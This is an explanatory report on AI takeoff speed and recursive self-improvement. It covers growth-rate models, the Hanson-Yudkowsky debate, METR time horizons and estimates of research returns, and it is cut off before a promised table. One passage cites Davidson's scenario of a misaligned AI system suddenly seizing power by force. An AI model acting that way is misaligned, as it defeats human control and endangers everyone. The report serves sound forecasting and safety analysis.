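# How fast AI could improve itself: growth rates, bottlenecks and the evidence on takeoff speed

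## What takeoff speed means and where the argument comes from

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Estimates run from days to many decades. Much of the disagreement concerns a feedback loop: AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, and each better system could speed up the next round of research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives some modest early examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Researchers have used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, and to help write the code for new AI systems. Nobody yet knows whether the loop will leave the pace of progress roughly unchanged, raise it for a while, or produce years of progress in months.

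Takeoff speed affects how much time people have to react. Tom Davidson (2023), in his *Takeoff speeds report*, points out that a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and less time for the technology to spread, so a single company or state is more likely to end up far ahead. He adds that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, it arrives later when takeoff is faster, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up the work.

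### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the argument down in 1965 and published it as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good also thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Nobody built one by then, but the failed forecast doesn't refute the argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

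Good's "unquestionably" does not follow, because a better designer may face a harder problem. Suppose that each machine does research twice as fast as its predecessor. If each improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the intervals between machines shrink from twelve months to nine to a little under seven. If each improvement takes three times as much work, the intervals grow from twelve months to eighteen to twenty-seven. Better machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first looks like an explosion. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and add that self-improvement may run short of something that AI cannot supply for itself, such as computing power or data.

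The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the missing quantity into his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 6*, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to increase, at first because human-level AI would attract money and attention, and later because the AI would pass a "crossover" beyond which it did most of the work of improving itself. He expected recalcitrance to stay level or fall, so he concluded that a takeoff lasting years or less was likely. Grace wrote out his reasoning in ten steps and did not think it held. She thought the most controversial step was the inference that rapid progress before crossover means either explosive growth or a crossover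 that is near. The equation is true by definition, so the whole dispute is about how optimisation power and recalcitrance will change.

### How to measure the speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs by the calendar time between a human-level machine and a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It is hard to say when a takeoff starts or ends because there is no agreed test for either "human-level" or "superintelligent".

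In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that can be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. Christiano thought AI would transform the economy moderately for some years before transforming it massively.

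Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical cases that would fail an equivalent test because an economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled within four times that number. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that far back are rough, so both cases are weak evidence. His more useful finding is that there were no later cases. Even the industrial revolution counts as slow. In the figures that Davidson tabulates, the doubling time fell from 223 years around 1820 to 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913, each time by a factor of less than three. A takeoff that was fast in Christiano's sense would be more abrupt than anything in recent economic history.

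Output responds late to advances in AI, though, so Davidson prefers to track what AI is able to do. His main measure is the time from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks from people to when it could readily take over all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes profitably within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace all the workers concerned.

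These measures can give different results for the same events. In an invented example, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all of them at the start of 2032, and a radically superintelligent system follows six months later. Regulators hold back its use and new factories take years to build, so world output first doubles within a single year in 2038, after a four-year doubling from 2031 to 2035. The takeoff lasts two years by Davidson's measure, which is faster than the roughly three he forecast. It is moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's test.

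AI's effect on the world can also be far more abrupt than the growth in its abilities. Davidson describes a world in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely while its abilities grow, until a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) suddenly takes power by force. He therefore separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", and thinks impact matters more but is harder to forecast.

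A gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Davidson's forecast to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that progress may look gradual and continuous only in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot.

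### One system or many firms

Yudkowsky had by then been arguing about takeoff for more than a decade. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden explosion of ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability". By fast, he meant weeks or hours. He expected the result to be far smarter than anything else around and to quickly make advances that would take humans decades.

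Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. He argued that tools have always helped make better tools, that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

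Hanson also cited the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that set out to do it. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson explained this by arguing that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. On that view, progress comes from many firms that buy from, copy and learn from each other, and no small group stays far ahead for long.

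Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He emphasized this factor most, and believed it explained why human brains had taken over the world when Engelbart's team had not. A computer mouse makes an engineer a little more productive without changing the engineer's mind, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system that does the designing.

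Neither man had much evidence. Engelbart's was a single team working with a different kind of tool, and the human brain is a single precedent that no engineer designed. Yudkowsky's claim also combines two separate ideas, since a takeoff could be fast without being local. If a dozen laboratories copied each other's methods, they might all go through it in the same few months. Hanson would then be right that laboratories improve one another but wrong about the pace.

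### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, and the term has caused a good deal of confusion. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, economists who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared its uses in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They write that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore agree on all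 the facts.

Grace's *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of how weak the feedback can be under the widest usage. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and the company's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is a real feedback loop, but it would take a very long time to have much effect.

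Here, as in Ord's usage, the term means any contribution by AI to making better AI. It covers everything from people doing nearly all the work with a little help from AI to AI doing all of it. It applies however fast or slow the improvement is.

One of the stronger claims is *self-sustaining acceleration*, the term Whitfill and Cunningham prefer. It means that progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the stock of computing power, stop growing. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee it, for the reason Good left out. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for acceleration that sustains itself for a time and then runs into a bottleneck.

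An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is a property of certain equations. This report calls that *singular growth*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects it; something the equations leave out would intervene first.

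### Software, chips and the units of progress

AI can speed up its own development by two main routes, software and chips. Ord describes the total labour that AI contributes to research as the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. On the software route, AI finds better algorithms, data and code, which raises efficiency while the stock of chips stays the same. An explosion by this route alone is called a *software intelligence explosion*. On the chip route, AI helps to design and make better hardware, which increases computing power. Early modellers such as Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and later Hans Moravec imagined AI labour speeding up Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips. Recent work has concentrated on software, where an improvement does not have to wait for a factory. Ord points out that a model in which only efficiency rises describes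 more and more AI workers of the same quality, so he calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound on what smarter workers could do.

Four quantities recur in the evidence. One is *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. A standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They caution that a fuller account would also cover what models can do with their training and whether some gains depend on scale.

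*Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory doubles its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, it has six times as much effective compute.

The other two quantities describe what a model can do. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Raw percentages are hard to compare, because 40% on a difficult mathematics test may be a better result than 80% on an easy one, so the index adjusts for how hard each test is. The zero point of its scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

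To measure a model's *time horizon*, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, gives the tasks to the model, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours measure the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may need only five minutes.

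Cunningham and colleagues rely on such measures but warn that both have flaws. They add that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while capabilities did not, for example if there were a hard ceiling on what models can do. Tripling algorithmic efficiency does not triple a time horizon or add a fixed number of points to the ECI, so researchers have to estimate how much a change in one affects the others.

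## What a modest monthly gain adds up to

Exponential growth can be slow enough to adapt to. A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every period, however small that percentage is. World output growing at 3% a year, for example, takes about 23 years to double. An intelligence explosion alarms people because the growth rate itself would keep rising.

Even at fixed rates, monthly gains that look similar soon produce very different totals. A gain of 5% a month multiplies a quantity by 1.8 in a year, 10% by 3.1 and 21% by almost ten. After five years the factors are 19, about 300 and about 93,000. AI is already improving at rates in this range. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculations, it grows about 10% a month. The highest estimate they list, tenfold a year, is equivalent to 21% a month.

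Suppose a measure of ability starts at 100. It could gain 10 points every month, or 10% every month. Or, as in an example of Ord's, it could gain 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on.

| Time | 10 points a month | 10% a month | 10%, then 20%, then 30% ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 6 months | 160 | 177 | 577 |
| 12 months | 220 | 314 | about 31,000 |
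| 24 months | 340 | 985 | about 8 billion |

After three months, the first two columns are almost the same. After twelve months, the rising rate has multiplied ability about 310-fold, a hundred times as much as the fixed 10% rate. The last row is included to show how soon something would have to interrupt the pattern.

Ord writes his example as a smooth curve, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, which gives about 1,340-fold after a year. The table's figure is lower because it applies the gains once a month, while his formula applies them continuously. This hardly matters for a fixed 10% gain (3.1-fold against 3.3-fold), but it makes a fourfold difference when the rate rises, which is one reason to ask how long each round of improvement takes.

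### The growth exponent

Models of recursive self-improvement often use one short equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

A measures ability, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly current ability affects the speed of improvement. Each time A doubles, the rate of improvement changes by a factor of 2^p. If p is 1, a system that is twice as good improves by twice as much each month, so the percentage gain stays the same. The percentage gain falls over time if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1.

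The table gives the time each doubling takes if the first one takes a year.

| p | Successive doublings, in months | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 12, 24, 48 | never |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24 | never |
| 1 (exponential) | 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4 | after about 15 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3 | after 2 years |

When p is below 1, growth continues and may not look slow. If p is 0.5, for example, ability eventually grows as the square of time, so each month adds more than the last even though the percentage gain shrinks.

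When p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With p at 2, the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months. The curve is a hyperbola, and this kind of growth is called singular. Hans Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* shows that bringing the exponent closer to 1 delays the singularity but never removes it. With p at 1.01 and the same first doubling, the singularity would be about 145 years away.

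Human population growth is a historical case with p close to 2. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population grew at a percentage rate roughly proportional to its size. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* dates the end of that pattern to about 1960. The equation had fit for a very long time, but it failed before the population got anywhere near infinity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption because friction in finite systems usually bends the curve into an S long before the singular date.

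The exponent p in the equation above may also change as A grows. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by treating p as an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement when A rises by 1%. It can fall if some part of the system has little room left to improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency.

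The equation describes how ability affects its own growth when the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. Laboratories have been adding both the whole time, so roughly exponential progress so far doesn't mean that p is 1.

### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

Growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity under this equation, but not under every equation. Ord replaces A^p with A log A, which makes the percentage growth rate rise with the logarithm of ability. Ability then eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

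A version with round numbers starts at 2 and squares itself every year. It reaches 4 after one year, then 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes 4 billion in the fifth year. This is called double-exponential growth, because the number of doublings completed grows exponentially. The successive doublings take about 12, 7, 5 and 4 months. They keep getting shorter, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Their total length grows without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does, whereas 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 2.

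Whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows over the range that matters in practice. The double exponential and the curve for p = 1.1 both take a year to double the first time. After five years, the double exponential has doubled 31 times and the p = 1.1 curve about six times. The p = 1.1 curve reaches infinity in its fifteenth year, but it stays behind the double exponential until the last instant before then. Ord's series of 10%, 20% and 30% also has no singularity, and in the long run it grows more slowly than a double exponential.

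Ord suggests one reason to expect A log A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil arrived at the same formula from a similar network effect. In his *Singularity is Near Appendix*, he prefers it to a power above 1 because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. That is a reason to reject formulas that lead to infinity, but it doesn't favour A log A over the many others that avoid it.

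Ord thinks that A log A occupies a narrow zone, and that growth would leave it if research tended to get even slightly harder. He expects growth of this general kind to be much more common once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also finds cases in which capability outgrows any fixed exponential without reaching a singularity.

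### Why a stretch of data cannot settle it

Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on how the rate of improvement changes with ability at every level, including levels no system has reached. Ord therefore treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. Slower growth later could prevent one, and much faster growth could follow a measured elasticity below 1.

The curves also look alike over short stretches. Moravec's earlier *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* remarks that a curve heading for a singularity might pass for an exponential partway along. For example, a quantity might equal 1 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. With ten years left, it would grow 11% over the next year and 12.5% over the year after that. Only very precise measurements would distinguish this from steady growth of about 12%.

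An S-curve is just as hard to spot from its lower half. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, growth that starts at 10% a month is still 9% when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to detect such differences. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Estimates for the newest models matter most for judging whether a trend is changing, but they are also the least certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less.

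So it is not surprising that people have drawn opposite forecasts from the same series. METR's original analysis found exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models from the series and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

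Ge and colleagues suggest why S-curves might look like an exponential. In their model, a system's ability is the product of what the base model can do and what training it to reason adds. As gains from larger base models level off, gains from reasoning take over, and the product keeps rising as long as new technologies replace old ones. Their S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but they concede that the comparison isn't fair. They minimised errors in the time horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the newest models, whereas METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. They also say the data alone cannot rule out either view. The time horizons of newer models have since risen well above their S-curve, which counts against a plateau in 2025 but doesn't show which curve progress is following.

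*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a fairer comparison by fitting every curve with the same statistical model, borrowed from educational testing. An exponential, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The exponential reaches a 50% time horizon of 125 years in July 2032, one of the accelerating curves reaches it in December 2029, and the curve that levels off almost never does. The author also tried a curve with a singularity, but the data barely moved the singularity's estimated date from the initial assumption. A commenter from METR objected that data going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or something slightly faster. When the author refitted the curves with the older AI models included, they still fit about equally well.

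Forecasts can therefore depend more on the assumed shape than on the data. For example, a forecasting model from the group AI Futures includes a factor for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. When *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* changed only that factor, from 0.92 to 1, the forecast date for superintelligence moved from July 2034 to some time after 2045. If each doubling took 0.92 times as long as the one before, p would be about 1.12, and no current measurement of AI progress is precise enough to reliably distinguish that from a p of 1.

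Longer records help somewhat. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) examined six series for the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. It rejected a plain exponential in all six, which indicates that growth had sped up. In most cases a hyperbola, which has a singularity, fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential, which has none, but the choice between them remained uncertain.

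### The same progress on different yardsticks

Even with more precise data, we would still have to decide what to measure. In chess, a program's Elo rating is a logarithm of its odds of winning, scaled so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially, by 33% a year. Leaving draws aside, its share of wins goes from 50% to 91% after eight years, 99% after sixteen and 99.9% after twenty-four, so by that measure progress almost stops. Ord complains that papers describe progress in chess as merely linear when they could equally call it exponential.

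Changing the measure of progress can even create a singularity. Suppose that a system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by a steady two percentage points a year, until it reaches 100% after five years. The average number of tasks between failures then goes from 10 to 12.5, 17, 25 and 50, and finally to infinity. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a physics term for a singularity that results from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one.

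He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could do tasks like those in METR's tests at any length. It might still learn poorly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might do much harder tasks with less computing power.

Whether the horizon can become infinite depends on why models fail long tasks. METR mentions a good argument that it will, which is that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can) should manage tasks of any length, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* answers that this holds if models fail because long tasks are too difficult for them. If they fail because of random slips, the horizon stays finite unless the slips stop completely. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour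 of a task has a 50% horizon of about 69 hours, and cutting the chance to 0.1% raises the horizon to about 690 hours. METR's longer tasks are harder and also have more steps, so its measure mixes the two causes.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* shows with real data how much the choice can matter. It defines a second horizon, the longest task at which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this was 4.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for the usual 50% horizon. The new measure doubled every 1.9 months and the old one every 6.8 months. For the new measure, a standard test for comparing fitted curves gave a hyperbola 0.99 of the weight of evidence and an exponential 0.01. For the 50% horizon, it slightly favoured the exponential, by 0.55 to 0.45.

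To reach infinity on the new measure, a model only has to be more reliable than those people at every length of task. The author warns that the result depends heavily on which models are included, and METR has played down its human results because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. I put little weight on the 0.99, but the contrast between the two measures doesn't depend on it.

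### What survives a change of scale

Switching from an ordinary scale to a logarithmic one preserves the ranking of systems and the date when AI passes a given level of ability. But it can change whether progress looks linear, exponential or faster. Exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, and double exponential growth becomes exponential.

A singularity is more robust to the choice of measure. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, so if one has a singularity, so does the other. Elo ratings and odds of winning are similar in this sense, but the percentage of games won is not similar to either because it cannot exceed 100.

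The strength of the feedback loop also does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the response of research effort to capability by the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If a new scale doubles every proportional gain in capability, the first response halves, the second doubles, and their product stays the same. The scale for algorithmic efficiency still matters, but there is a natural way to measure it, by the computing power saved.

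Comparisons of calendar time don't depend on the scale used to measure ability. Ord gives the example of AI that makes all progress ten times as fast, so that each year brings what people alone would have achieved in a decade. This is true whether ability is measured in Elo points, odds or percentages. Ability that had been tripling every year would still grow exponentially, but it would triple about every five weeks.

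## Whether research gets harder faster than AI labour grows

The growth exponent describes how a feedback loop behaves, but not why it should be above or below 1. Economists usually derive it from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995, long before AI did any research. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithms:

new ideas per year = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the algorithmic efficiency reached so far, and "new ideas" means the yearly improvement in A. L is the amount of research labour, and k again sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two ways in which research produces less than its funders hope for.

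The first is duplication. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress in a year. They usually make less, because some unknowingly pursue the same idea and others wait for a colleague's result. With λ at 0.6, doubling the researchers raises yearly progress by 52%.

The second is that ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.4, the team's annual percentage gain shrinks by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles, because the team has already made the easier improvements. With these values of λ and β, the number of researchers has to grow by 59% each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing.

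Suppose that AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour therefore grows by 100%, which is more than the 59% needed to keep the same pace, so the next doubling is quicker. If λ were 0.4 and β 0.6, each doubling would require 183% more labour. AI would supply only 100% more, so progress would slow down.

L is now proportional to A, so the rate of improvement is proportional to A^λ × A^(1−β), or A^(1+λ−β). The growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Most authors express this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1. In the example used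 against Good's argument, r is about 1.7 when each improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the last, and about 0.6 when it takes three times as much.

Working out how much AI labour grows when algorithms improve requires an assumption. If better algorithms make AI cheaper to run, a laboratory can run proportionally more copies. If they make AI cheaper to train, the laboratory gets a more capable system instead of more copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but calls this "potentially questionable". The assumed increase could be too low, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The distinction between training and running matters because existing estimates of r for AI research use the cost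 of training, while the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on the cost of running it.

### Direction and speed

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r. How quickly this happens depends on the gap between λ and β, and on how fast efficiency is growing when AI takes over the research. The table applies the equation to invented values. "Pace" means the percentage growth rate of efficiency, compounded continuously.

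| λ | β | r | Growth of efficiency at the start | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3-fold a year | ten times as fast after 4.1 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 10-fold a year | ten times as fast after 2.0 years |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3-fold a year | ten times as fast after 8.2 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 3-fold a year | half as fast after 4.6 years |

In the top row, the pace rises with A^0.2, so it becomes ten times as fast only once efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. That would take ten and a half years if efficiency kept tripling every year, but the acceleration cuts it to 4.1 years. The top three rows have the same value of r, yet the time needed to reach a tenfold pace varies fourfold. Efficiency can still rise a lot when r is below 1. In the bottom row, it rises 32-fold before the pace has halved.

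Progress could also surge at the start, whatever r is. Once AI can do all of the research, a laboratory may suddenly have far more labour than its human staff ever supplied. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who make this point in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), guess that this could cut software's doubling time from about six months to one or two months.

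They then follow what happens after a first doubling that takes one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but software has still improved about 30-fold in ten months, which would have taken two and a half years at the old rate. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Both sequences leave out duplication, so the real slowdown or speed-up would probably be milder.

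### Estimates of r

Ideas have become harder to find in most fields that economists have examined. According to Chan and colleagues, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found in 2020 that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required substantially more research labour over time. β is therefore above 0 in those fields, but r could still be 1 or higher, because it also depends on how much the extra researchers achieve.

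Research on computer chips needed ever more people but still had very high returns. According to Forethought, Davidson found in earlier work that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For the graphics chips used in AI, it halved about five times per doubling between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be somewhat too high, and they measure returns to spending, which covers equipment as well as labour, so r for labour alone would be lower. These returns did not lead to explosive growth because better chips did not replace the people who designed them.

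For software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared the growth of efficiency in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. Forethought gives their central estimate for computer vision as 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard technique for finding the best allocation of resources) and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) needs. The highest is 3.5, for programs that solve logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson think vision is the most relevant of these fields to modern AI, but the estimates vary so widely that the answer depends heavily on which field is chosen.

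They also try a broader check across all kinds of algorithms. The median improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This would put r at about 4, though they warn that the assumptions behind the estimate are questionable.

They reach their own best guess by adjusting the estimates for things the data leave out. They think r might double when abilities that efficiency figures miss are counted, and rise by up to a factor of two again when improvements made after a model's main training run are included. That gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing. These adjustments are judgements, not measurements, and the final range includes both an explosion and a fizzle.

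*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

They measure research labour by counting the different people who published papers in a subfield. This count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the subfield borrowed if they defined it too narrowly, and includes people who contributed nothing if they defined it too widely. Either mistake distorts r if the miscounted group grew at a different rate from the rest. Counting authors also treats a student's first paper and the work of a leading laboratory as equal amounts of labour.

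These estimates are less independent than the number of publications suggests. Ho worked on both Epoch AI's field-by-field estimates and the later ones with Whitfill. Whitfill also co-wrote with Cunningham, and Eth and Davidson co-wrote with Chan. A shared mistake in measuring research labour could therefore affect much of the literature.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimating r also requires a figure for how fast efficiency has grown, and published estimates differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list three main estimates for language models. Ho and others (2024) put the improvement at threefold a year, Whitfill and two co-authors (2025) at 3.5-fold, and Ho (2026) at tenfold.

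The figures differ partly because they count different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. It is based on models released between 2012 and 2023, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The other two also cover post-training, in which developers refine the model and teach it to reason through problems. Post-training has become much more important since 2023, but developers publish too little about its use of computing power for anyone to measure its trend reliably.

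The tenfold figure is therefore a best guess. Ho gives it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The published estimates of pretraining progress he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error.

Ho describes two ways of making such estimates. One is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computing power, and draw a line through them. Often only a handful of models are suitable, and some lines have implied absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates ability to computing power and release date. Ho used this method for one of his own estimates and assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Whitfill has argued that this assumption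 could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

A much higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws lines through the models that set a new record for reaching a given ability with the least computing power, then averages the slopes using subjective weights. This measures how fast the computing power needed to match an existing leading model falls. Developers can reduce it through distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older, stronger "teacher" model. Ho mentions DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability at about 3% of the training cost. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so the catch-up rate probably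 overstates how fast the frontier would advance on fixed chips.

Similar estimates can also be misleading when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets out three such estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result halves. Epoch AI's estimate of training costs implies eight months. A guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, implies six, and prices imply seven and a half after allowing for cheaper hardware.

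The choice makes a large difference to r. On a steady path, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown two- to threefold a year, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. The table shows what r would be if all improvements in algorithms came from those staff.

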